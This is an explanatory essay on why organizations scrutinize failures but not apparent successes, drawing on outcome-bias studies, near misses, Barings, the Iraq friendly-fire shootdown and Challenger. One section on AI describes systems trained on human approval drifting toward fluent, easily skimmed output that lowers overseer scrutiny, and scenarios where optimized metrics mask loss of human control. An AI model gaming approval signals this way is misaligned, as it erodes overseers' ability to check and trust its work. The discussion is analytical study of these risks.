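# Why organizations scrutinize failures and wave through apparent successes

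## Good results, sound decisions and the question of what to check

Organizations routinely investigate bad results but seldom ask how good ones came about. Psychologists, economists and sociologists who study accidents have all examined this habit, and they do not all agree that it is a mistake. More recently, it has come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some worry that people will stop checking systems whose results keep improving.

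The scrutiny of failure is most formal in aviation. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, must investigate every accident that involves a civil aircraft. The code's general provisions require it to establish the facts, the circumstances and the cause or probable cause. When a company reports a record quarter, auditors will check its accounts at the end of the year, as they would in a bad year, but usually nobody has the job of finding out whether the profit came from skill, luck or a risk that has not yet gone wrong. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, remarked in passing that governments rarely appoint a commission to look into a policy that worked. Francesca Gino and Gary Pisano called the habit of examining failures but not successes "failure-to-ask-why syndrome"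 in a Harvard Business Review article that CBS News summarized.

Scrutiny here means making an effort to find out how a result came about, beyond reading the result itself. An editor scrutinizes a story by calling the reporter's sources, but not by counting its readers.

The distinction matters because in another sense people study success all the time, as business books do. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) described the work of its researcher Denrell, who complained of nearly the opposite fault. In Denrell's view, managers study and copy successful firms but hardly ever look at the firms that did the same things and failed. The two complaints are compatible because someone who copies a winner has already assumed that the winner's methods produced the win, and scrutiny would begin by questioning that assumption.

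### A decision and its result

Decision analysts treat it as basic that a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one can turn out well. People can use only the information available when they decide, so what comes to light afterwards doesn't make the decision better or worse. Mark Otto and MinJae Lee, two statisticians, compare this to forecasting in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). A forecaster who works from data up to today will be late to detect a sudden shift in the series, even with a sound model. An analyst who fits a curve to the whole series a year later has data from after the shift and can fit it easily, so it would be unfair to judge the forecast against that curve.

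A decision or process can be sound or flawed, and its result can be good or bad. Otto and Lee name the four combinations, partly with poker terms. A sound decision is a deserved win if the result is good and a bad beat if the result is bad. The right response to a bad beat is to leave the process alone. A flawed decision with a bad result gets its just deserts, and one with a good result is dumb luck. They regard dumb luck as the most damaging of the four because the reward comes before anyone has noticed the flaw, and the natural next step is to repeat the decision. They conclude that good outcomes should get the same audit as bad ones.

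Even from the inside, it can be hard to tell which combination of decision and result one is looking at. Otto and Lee describe a case from American duck hunting, where regulators used a model built to learn from each season's results. In a dry year, with little pond habitat and few ducks, the model still prescribed a liberal season, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would be informative. The technical team went along with it, and learned only later that none of the regulatory teams had taken the full season on offer. Otto and Lee leave open whether the decision was good or other people's restraint rescued it, and the result could not have settled the question.

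Results can still be evidence about decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that the decision maker often knew things the judge does not, and the outcome is then a clue to what those things were. When the judge knows only the outcome, they think it reasonable to start from the guess that a disaster followed from a badly made decision. They use the term outcome bias only for cases in which the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome adds no relevant information. Their experiments found that even then, people rated decisions better or worse depending on the outcome.

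### Success that only looks like success

An apparent success is a result that looks good on the measure in use, whether or not the work or decision behind it was sound. Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, had one in its draft accounts for 1994. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official British inquiry, those accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. They left out £185 million that Nick Leeson, the head of its futures subsidiary in Singapore, had lost that year through unauthorized trading and hidden in secret accounts. The Independent, reporting on the same inquiry, wrote that Leeson had never made money from trading in three years in Singapore.

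Leeson's secret accounts were hidden from Barings' managers, but the profits from his authorized business were not. That business was arbitrage, which here meant exploiting price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, and the managers considered it low-risk. At one point they acknowledged that it was bringing in more than 60 percent of the revenue of the group's derivatives operations worldwide. The inquiry found that management did not question how such a low-risk business could be so profitable until it was too late. An internal audit in August 1994 had pointed to many of the weaknesses in the Singapore office, but managers acted on its recommendations slowly or not at all.

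The delay was expensive. At the end of December 1994, the hidden loss was a little over £200 million, against recorded group capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank might have survived if the loss had been discovered then. Administrators took charge on February 26, 1995, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer announced the inquiry the next day. By then the loss had reached £827 million.

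Barings is a vivid case, which makes it slightly misleading. It involved deliberate concealment, which most flawed work does not, and people know about it because the bank collapsed. Nobody writes about the trading desk whose profits looked too good but turned out to be real, so readers cannot infer from Barings how often checking a suspicious success uncovers a problem.

Some good results come much closer to failure than they look. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance played a role in averting failure, such as an airliner landing on the wrong runway when that runway is empty. The International Civil Aviation Organization's official definition, as quoted in a Georgetown University news story on an airline study, is wider. It covers any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected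 the safety of a flight, and it does not mention luck. The narrower definition is more useful here because an observer who looks only at the result misses the part that chance played. Dillon and Tinsley found that people rated a manager whose project had a near miss about as highly as one whose project simply succeeded.

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of a goal that is harder to measure, such as the number of reported crimes in place of the amount of crime. Proxy divergence occurs when the proxy keeps improving while the goal improves less, stalls or gets worse. For example, reported crime may fall because victims have given up calling the police.

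### A thousand projects

An example helps to show why sensible people disagree about what to check. Suppose an organization runs 1,000 projects and uses a flawed process in 100 of them, but nobody knows which. Projects with a flawed process fail 10 percent of the time, and those with a sound one fail 2 percent of the time.

| | Good result | Bad result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound process | 882 | 18 | 900 |
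| Flawed process | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 972 | 28 | 1,000 |

Of the 28 failures, 10 (36 percent) come from a flawed process, compared with 90 of the 972 successes (about 9 percent). Someone with time to review only a few projects should therefore start with the failures. Finding a flaw takes about three reviews of failed projects or about eleven of successful ones, assuming that a review always finds the flaw if there is one.

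Yet 90 of the 100 flaws are in projects that succeeded. An organization that thoroughly investigates every failure but no successes will fix ten flawed processes and leave ninety unchanged. If the ninety teams that use them each run another project the same way, about nine of the new projects will fail.

The table also shows how little one good result reveals. Before any results are in, a given project has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. A success lowers that chance only to 9.3 percent, whereas a failure more than triples it. A long record is more informative. If every team ran ten projects and each result were independent of the last, about 35 of the 100 flawed teams and 735 of the 900 sound ones would have ten straight successes. A team with a perfect record would then have about a 4.5 percent chance of being flawed. A good track record therefore justifies some trust, but that trust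 builds more slowly than most people would guess.

Checking failures first finds more flawed projects than checking at random only if flawed projects fail more often than sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects are flawed, and flawed and sound projects both fail 2 percent of the time, perhaps because the flaw does its damage years later or somewhere the organization does not look. Then 2 of the 20 failures are flawed, which is 10 percent, the same share as among all projects.

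### Four views and what divides them

One view is that the habit is an error of judgment, in which people take a good result as proof of a good decision, even when it proves nothing, and so see no reason to look further. A second view is that the problem develops gradually, as each uneventful success makes the usual precautions seem a little less necessary, until everyday practice is far from what the rules prescribe. A third view, which economists have worked out formally, is that investigating only the results that fall below some level is a sound use of limited attention. A fourth view is that the pattern is overstated, because organizations examine good results more, or learn less from their failures, than critics suggest.

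A person could hold more than one of these views. A manager might be right to check failures first but wrong about what the unchecked successes prove. The disagreement is about three questions of fact.

If people check just as carefully after a run of good results as they did before, there is no effect of success to explain. If they check less, that alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because a team with a long clean record deserves somewhat less checking.

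In the table, flawed projects fail more often than sound ones, so the case for checking failures first is strong. If flawed projects failed no more often than sound ones, that case would disappear. Real organizations lie somewhere between, and the strength of the case probably differs a good deal between a runway, where problems tend to be obvious, and a trading book, where a secret account can hide them.

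Reviewing all 972 successes would take about 35 times as much work as reviewing the 28 failures, but the organization could review a sample instead. With time for 100 reviews, it could examine every failure and 72 randomly chosen successes, and expect to find about 17 flaws, compared with 10 from the failures alone. Whether the extra seven are worth 72 more reviews depends on how much harm a flaw does if it is left in place. Even people who investigate only failures have limited attention. Under the U.S. Code, one purpose of the NTSB's accident database is to help the Board choose which accidents to investigate and where to put limited resources.

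### The argument about AI

The argument about AI is usually presented as a single claim, that people will stop checking these systems as they get better, just when checking matters most. It contains three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The old worry that success lowers scrutiny also applies to AI. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me* and heard that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile.

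Developers train and select AI systems using measurable proxies, such as test scores or users' approval, hoping to get qualities they can't measure as well. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the shared finding of research on this law, which is that the gap between proxy and true quality grows with optimization pressure, whatever the system's intentions. A growing gap doesn't necessarily harm the goal, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines what happens as selection for a high proxy score gets stronger, and finds that the result depends on whether the true goal or the proxy's error is more prone to extreme values. If the goal is, very high scores mostly reflect real quality and optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, the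 link between score and goal fades toward nothing, and past that point pushing the score higher makes the goal worse.

The argument also claims that people check less where and when the score diverges from the goal. This claim makes the argument alarming, but it does not follow from the other two. Users might relax mainly on routine tasks where the proxy works well, and developers might check most carefully whatever they are optimizing hardest.

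Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, come closest to giving a mechanism for the coincidence. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and often judge AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) by signals such as how often users disapprove. A tired overseer approves quickly, based on a fluent explanation. If developers count that approval as a success, training favors output that is confident, smooth and easy to skim, which makes the next overseer less likely to look closely. Approval then rises, partly because scrutiny has fallen, without a rise in well-scrutinized, correct action. They present this as a potential loop in a position paper and have not measured it in a working system.

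Others have made the argument about whole societies. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes a world that optimizes ever more powerfully for what it can measure, such as profit instead of value to consumers, or a reported sense of security instead of safety. Looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals, so the usual warning signs would be missing, and people really would get richer for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy that thrives by traditional metrics while less and less of its activity has to do with human needs, and suggests that growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift. These are scenarios, not measurements, but they raise the stakes of the third claim, because a society in that position would see record results year after year, with no crash to prompt an investigation.

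A direct test would have to follow the same work over time as the system improves, recording the score, the quality the score is meant to measure, and how closely people check the work.

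## The view that it is an error of judgment

The simplest explanation, from psychologists who study judgment, is that people don't look into a good result because they take it as proof of a good decision. To show that this is a mistake, an experimenter has to make sure that people couldn't learn anything new about the decision from the result.

### Judges who already know the odds

Baron and Hershey presented every decision as a gamble with stated odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain and has had to give up work he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Readers of either version know the risk as precisely as the physician did, so they learn nothing from the death about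 whether operating was wise.

In the first of five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical cases on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to rate the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. On average, they rated successful cases 0.70 points higher than otherwise identical failures. The physician's choice to operate on the heart patient averaged 0.85 when the man lived and -0.05, close to neutral, when he died. Across 140 matched pairs, the students rated the success higher 44.3 percent of the time and the failure higher 9.3 percent.

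The two ratings were equal in the remaining 46.4 percent of pairs, but the design probably hid some of the bias. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, although all seven had favored successes, and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

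Real medical decisions are less tidy than the one described, so the students may have suspected the physician of knowing more than the page told them. Another experiment addressed this by using money and a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he got nothing. Their ratings of the safe choice also depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

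To address the possibility that people simply use "bad decision" to mean a decision that turned out badly, Baron and Hershey ran a version with 29 people and used a person's ratings only if that person had said outcomes should not affect them. They also asked participants to predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained that the physician only made the choice and that hospital staff performed the operation. Success still raised the decision ratings by 2.90 points on the 60-point scale and the competence ratings by 3.41 points. The effects are small, but a competence rating is closer than a decision rating to what an organization uses to decide whom to promote.

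In the last experiment, each of 111 students read about a classmate who twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck whose mix of colors was unknown. Some students read that the classmate tried the mystery deck first, lost, and switched to the ordinary deck, which was sensible because the black card suggested that the mystery deck was short of red ones. Others read that the classmate won with the mystery deck and then switched away from it, which made less sense. Although the loser had made the better decision, 13 students who read about the winner became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only one became less willing. Among those who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

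Why people do this is less clear. An outcome may draw attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table, for example, would make the risk of death seem a stronger reason against operating. When 41 people in an experiment rated the importance of each argument, this pattern appeared for physicians' decisions about surgery but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why. They also suggest that judging by results is a useful rule that people apply too widely, even when they already have the facts. Some people also seem to regard luck as a personal trait; one participant wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions."

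### The 2023 replication

Twenty students is a small sample for a finding that other researchers have cited more than a thousand times. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with its matching failure or repeat an earlier answer. This is also closer to real life, where a manager sees only one outcome of a decision.

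The effect was larger than in 1988. On the same scale from -3 to 3, successful decisions averaged 1.78 and failed ones 0.68. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. By convention, researchers call 0.8 large. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the originals, because the designs differ. They also used a single scenario, and before giving a rating, every participant had to say whether the operation had succeeded, which may have made them think more about the outcome.

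Most of the 1988 students said that outcomes should not count, but in 2023 most people said they should, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). This complicates the psychologists' case, because someone who thinks outcomes should count is being consistent when they rate the successful surgeon higher. A decision analyst would say that this person has the wrong standard for a good decision, which is a different fault from failing to follow one's own standard. The 44 people who said outcomes probably or definitely should not count provide a better test of that second fault. They too favored the successful decision, with a d of 0.64, although in so small a group the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

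Neither the original study nor the replication had a group that learned no outcome, so they can't show whether success makes a decision look better than it was or failure makes it look worse. This is a serious gap in explaining why successes escape scrutiny, because only the first effect would give people false comfort about a good result.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports a study of 191 clinicians, mostly emergency physicians, that included a group not told the outcome. In three of four cases, clinicians rated the care lower when told of a bad outcome than when told of a good one or none. In the fourth case, which the researchers had designed as an example of excellent care, the outcome made no difference. This is good evidence that failure lowers ratings, but much weaker evidence that success raises them. If the main effect is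 an unfair penalty for failure, part of the imbalance comes from organizations being too hard on their failures.

### People who judge for a living

Unlike students and online volunteers, physicians who review other physicians' work have a stake in getting these judgments right, since their opinions can decide a malpractice case. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge.

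The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The injury's severity made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Those are large shifts for experts working in their own field. But every patient in the study suffered some harm, so Caplan and colleagues compared degrees of harm and included no successes. The cases also came from real malpractice files, which lacked the clear odds given in the heart-surgery story, and a reviewer might reasonably have taken a grave injury as a hint about something the file left out.

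Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, summarized a talk in which Cheney described a companion study. Pairs of reviewers independently read the same claim files. Their agreement about the quality of care was fair to good overall but only slight when the injury was temporary. Cheney thought this showed a basic weakness in a legal system that relies so heavily on expert witnesses.

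A more recent experiment comes closer to everyday supervision. In June 2023, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center, in the Netherlands, read six cases with ambiguous diagnoses and graded the trainee's reasoning from 1 to 10, with 5 or below counting as insufficient. The versions of each case differed only in the final sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. According to *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, the average grade was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25, just above the cutoff for insufficient, after a bad one.

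The supervisors' written comments may matter more here than their grades. About 88 percent of the points in their negative feedback were specific, compared with 44 percent in their positive feedback, and this held whatever the outcome. Trainees therefore usually learned exactly what they had done wrong, but often received only general praise for what they had done right.

### Basketball coaches after one-point games

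All of this evidence concerns what people say about other people's decisions. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) instead examines when coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) change their own strategy, measured by changes to the starting line-up.

The test depends on very close games. A coach can learn something about the team from a 20-point loss and would be right to respond, but learns almost the same thing from a one-point loss as from a one-point win. Price reports in *The Blame Game*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that one-point winners and one-point losers had nearly identical winning percentages over the five games before and the five games after. If coaches responded only to information, the chance of a new line-up should rise smoothly as the margin gets worse, with no jump between winning by one and losing by one.

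In data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starters after a close loss than after a close win. According to *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, from the economists' university, BYU, coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, which would make a change about 33 percent more likely after a loss. Both figures show more changes after losses, but the 17 percent figure seems safer to use because it comes from one of the researchers and describes the jump at the line between winning and losing.

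Opponents' free throws provide a second check, because a coach has practically no influence over whether they go in and betting markets cannot predict which team will be luckier. On purely rational grounds, they should not affect the coach's choice of starters. Yet when opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70 percent, the coach was slightly more likely, by about half a percentage point, to change the starters for the next game.

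*Replication: Do Coaches Stick with What Barely Worked?* (2023) confirms the finding for the NBA and reports the same pattern in the top women's professional league, college basketball and the National Football League. The bias has weakened over time in some instances, possibly because coaches or their employers are learning.

It is less clear which half of the pattern is the mistake. Platt told BYU that narrow losers overreact and narrow winners are complacent, but the economists estimated only the effect of hasty changes after defeats, which was about one extra loss per team per season. Taken at face value, that is a reason to change less after losing, but it does not show that coaches would gain by changing more after winning. A coach could also scrutinize a win without changing the line-up, for example by studying the film closely and then starting the same five players.

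The coaches may also behave this way to protect their jobs. In all but one of the 46 seasons before Price wrote, at least one team fired its coach partway through, usually because it was losing. A coach who fears being fired has good reason to be seen doing something after a loss, even if he knows the loss was bad luck. The error of judgment would then belong mainly to his employers.

In medicine, too, a marginally good result can mislead people into continuing what they were doing. Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, gave randomized scenarios to 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians. Both groups were more likely to continue a dubious treatment, or to recommend continuing it, if symptoms had improved slightly after it began, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence.

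### Near misses

Near misses are the hardest case for anyone who judges by results, because the result is fine but the danger was real. Dillon and Tinsley found that people rated near-miss managers much like successful ones, and that their ratings of a manager whose mission failed differed significantly from both. The raters included students as well as employees and contractors of NASA, the American space agency. Experience in an organization that depends on noticing close calls did not remove the effect.

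Treating a near miss as an ordinary success throws away evidence. Suppose that half of the aircraft in a fleet are sturdy and half are fragile, but nobody knows which. On any flight, a sturdy aircraft has a 1 percent chance of a near miss and a 0.1 percent chance of an accident. For a fragile one, both chances are ten times as high. Before any flights, an aircraft picked at random has a 0.55 percent chance of an accident on its next flight. After an uneventful flight, that chance falls to about 0.53 percent. After a near miss, it rises to about 0.92 percent even though the aircraft landed safely, because the aircraft is now ten times as likely to be fragile as sturdy.

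In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley compared the choices of people who had information about earlier near misses with the choices of people who did not. In one experiment, described in their supplementary material, both groups saw the same data on failures, and the near-miss group had just one extra paragraph. The people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

This need not be irrational. If a hazard has come up many times without causing disaster, it may be less dangerous than people feared, and a careful observer should lower the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that it did not account for their results. They distinguish the calculated probability of failure from felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems. Their participants felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. If people's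 estimate of the odds has not changed, it is much harder to defend their taking a bigger risk because it feels safer.

The process begins when chance prevents a failure. Observers record a success, and the manager keeps a good reputation. People who know the history then feel safer, whatever they believe about the odds, and choose something riskier. Dillon and Tinsley tested the middle of this sequence in separate studies, but they did not follow one group of people through all of it.

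Whether a near miss reassures people depends largely on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied this in a 2012 paper whose abstract Schneier quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. When people see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they take it as a sign that the system can cope, so they underestimate the danger the next time and take more risk. The researchers call this a resilient near miss. When people see it as a disaster that almost happened, they take it as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious. The paper's settings include Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

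People can take the same outcome as a sign of safety or of danger. A family whose house has come through three hurricanes undamaged may conclude that it is safe. If the third storm dropped a tree where they usually park, they may decide to leave before the fourth. The house is equally strong in both cases, but the fallen tree makes it easy to imagine a worse outcome.

*Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health professionals, says the research is unequivocal that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. It adds that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing them as warnings before anything bad has happened. Tinsley later wrote that dysfunctional leadership can sometimes explain why organizations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

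### From a rating to an investigation

Most of these experiments measured ratings rather than decisions about whether to investigate, so they are only indirect evidence about organizations that never ask why a project went well. A hospital director might think better of a surgeon whose patient lived and still send the case for review.

In the experiments, Baron and Hershey's students were also given the information that scrutiny is supposed to produce, including the options, the odds and everything the physician knew, without having to look for it. In an organization, somebody has to decide whether to investigate at all. A manager who hasn't investigated has little to go on except the result, and relying on it is then much easier to defend.

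If people favor successes even when they have all the facts, reviewing more successes may achieve less than reformers hope. The reviewers will know the outcome, and they may judge the decision sound because it worked.

Organizations also have rules, which individual raters do not. The NTSB has to investigate a civil aviation accident regardless of how its staff feel about the pilot, and a company could similarly require reviews of a sample of its successes. Ratings by people working alone cannot show whether a committee would correct its members' biases or reinforce them.

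In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported that people test unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones, which they called motivated skepticism. After a bad quarter, the obvious conclusion is that management made mistakes, so managers have a reason to ask whether the figures are right, whether a competitor did something unusual and whether the weather was to blame. If the quarter was good, the obvious conclusion is that they are good at their jobs, and few people question it. The managers at Barings who did not ask how low-risk trading could be so profitable fit this pattern, although Leeson was also working to deceive them.

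Motivated skepticism predicts more checking after failure, but not necessarily better checking. People who want to escape a conclusion look for evidence against it and may stop once they find some. They may settle for blaming a junior employee, for instance, because that spares everyone else. In health care, *Investigators are human too* notes that most recommendations after serious incidents are weak ones, such as reminders and retraining, which target individual behavior and leave things like equipment design unchanged. Self-protection is only one possible reason, since a reminder is also cheaper than a new machine.

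The other finding comes from auditing. Joseph Brazel and colleagues reported in 2016 that supervisors rate auditors lower when their extra checking finds nothing. This is outcome bias applied to scrutiny. An auditor who spends two days on something odd in the accounts has made the same decision whether or not there turns out to be an error. But the auditor looks sharp only if there is one, and otherwise has gone over budget with nothing to show for it.

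Such a penalty would most affect people who review successes. In the example of the thousand projects, a reviewer of failed projects finds no flaw about 64 percent of the time, and a reviewer of successful ones finds none about 91 percent of the time. If each review that finds nothing slightly damages the reviewer's reputation, reviewing successes is bad for the reviewer's career, even where the flaws it would uncover are worth the organization's money. Even an employee who fully understood outcome bias, and so knew that a good result doesn't prove a good decision, would have a reason not to review successes.

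## The view that success loosens practice over time

Safety researchers worry more about how success changes later work than about people overrating a lucky decision. In their view, after a run of good results, people drop steps that never seem to matter and accept damage that has never caused an accident.

If this view is right, a good track record is weaker evidence than it appears. Ten straight successes count in a team's favor only if it ran the tenth project the same way as the first.

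### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft belonged to an operation that protected Kurdish refugees by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone, and the same AWACS radar and control plane was directing them. Almost two years of inquiries identified no culprit. Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, had himself been a victim of friendly fire. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the shootdown to what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure."

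The written rules should have made the mistake almost impossible. Fighters had to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft went in. Inside the zone, every aircraft was supposed to switch to a particular radio frequency and transmit identification code 52. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters entered about an hour before the fighters. They stayed on the frequency for flights on their way to the zone and kept transmitting code 42, the code for friendly aircraft flying in Turkey.

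Two of these departures had sensible local reasons. The helicopters had an official exemption from waiting for the sweep because they flew so often to the Army's forward headquarters in Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. Nobody told the fighter pilots about the exemption. The fighters had new anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked, and the operation's commander later testified that staff had therefore presented the helicopters' use of the other frequency to him as a safety measure. The fighter pilots had orders to switch off the anti-jamming feature when talking to several types of aircraft with older radios, but the Black Hawk was not on the list.

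Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead fighter pilot picked up a low, slow contact on radar. It did not return code 52. A second identification system gave the right response for one second and then nothing for four or five, which investigators never fully explained. The AWACS crew first told him they saw nothing at that spot. When he called again, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly. The pilot flew past, checked a book of silhouettes and decided he was looking at Hinds, Russian-made helicopters that Iraq used. His wingman radioed "tally two." The lead pilot took this as agreement, and both pilots fired. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

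Snook divides the history of such an accident into four stages, which *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) summarizes for safety managers. In the first, planners write rules for a tightly coupled situation, where each unit's actions immediately affect the others. They tend to imagine the worst case, partly because they don't want to be blamed if it happens. In the second, units follow the rules, although on an ordinary day they hardly depend on each other and many of the rules look pointless. In the third, they adapt as people learn the job from coworkers instead of the manual, and every uneventful day makes it harder to persuade them that the original rule was worth the trouble. The fourth begins when a rare event makes the units depend on each other again.

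Each unit has adjusted its own practice but assumes that the others still follow the written rules. In Iraq, the fighter pilots had repeatedly heard that there would be no friendly helicopters in the zone, and the written rules didn't allow any there before the sweep. The Army's way of flying worked as long as its helicopters and the Air Force's fighters kept out of each other's way.

Drift does not fully explain the shootdown. An Air Force official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, and some had little to do with years without incident. The fighter pilots had trained on photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks these two carried. The exemption from the sweep was also official, rather than a habit that had developed unnoticed. Leveson and colleagues put more of the fault on officers higher in the command, who allowed special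 arrangements for the helicopters without making sure that the fighters' procedures matched.

The years before the shootdown were not entirely quiet either. Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993 they had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and had argued that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The Army put new radios in the helicopters only after the shootdown. This was a failure to act on a warning, rather than an absence of warnings because everything was going well.

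Drift is hard to study because researchers usually start from an accident. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, found no direct empirical research on drift and noted that everything known about it came from looking back after something had gone wrong. Critics can therefore object that drift is visible only in hindsight. Starting from accidents also means nobody knows how many units have departed just as far from their rules without harming anyone.

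### How burned O-rings became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch decision because she suspected misconduct. In a passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she considered broken rules essential to misconduct, so she picked the three most controversial violations for close study. In her 1996 book on the disaster, she concluded that NASA's own rules allowed the actions that had looked like violations. She called what had happened normalization of deviance, the process by which people come to accept an anomaly that has done no harm as normal.

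The anomaly was in the joints between the steel segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Nobody expected hot gas from the burning fuel to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, responded to damage in tests and flights by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

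In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In a memo he wrote for his branch chief in January 1978, he warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure" unless the joint sealed properly, but NASA went ahead with it.

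On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. No one reported the damage at NASA's top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall managers accepted that they could not rely on the second ring as a backup. They changed the joint's official rating from "Criticality 1R," where R stood for redundant, to "Criticality 1," and the shuttle continued to fly.

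In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Gas got past the primary ring in one joint and reached the secondary ring, leaving blackened putty between them, which meant the joint had nearly failed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers at first took this as a strong warning, but later analysis made it look weak. The erosion was within the range they had seen before, the secondary ring was undamaged, and Florida was unlikely to be that cold again. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work was a low priority, and they still had none when the forecast for Challenger's launch turned cold.

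After another flight in 1985, engineers found erosion on a secondary ring, so the primary ring must have failed. This time NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches. According to the Presidential Commission, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, then regularly waived it. The waivers illustrate Vaughan's point, since waiving a constraint was an official procedure.

The Columbia board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, gave perhaps the clearest explanation of how the standard moved. The first time a ring burned, engineers concluded that the design could tolerate the damage. After that, they took a burned ring as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted, rather than as a sign that something unplanned was happening. Each time worse damage caused no disaster, they widened the range of what they considered normal, which the board compared to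 an elastic waistband. Several clean flights usually followed a bad one, so the engineers got reassurance along with the warnings.

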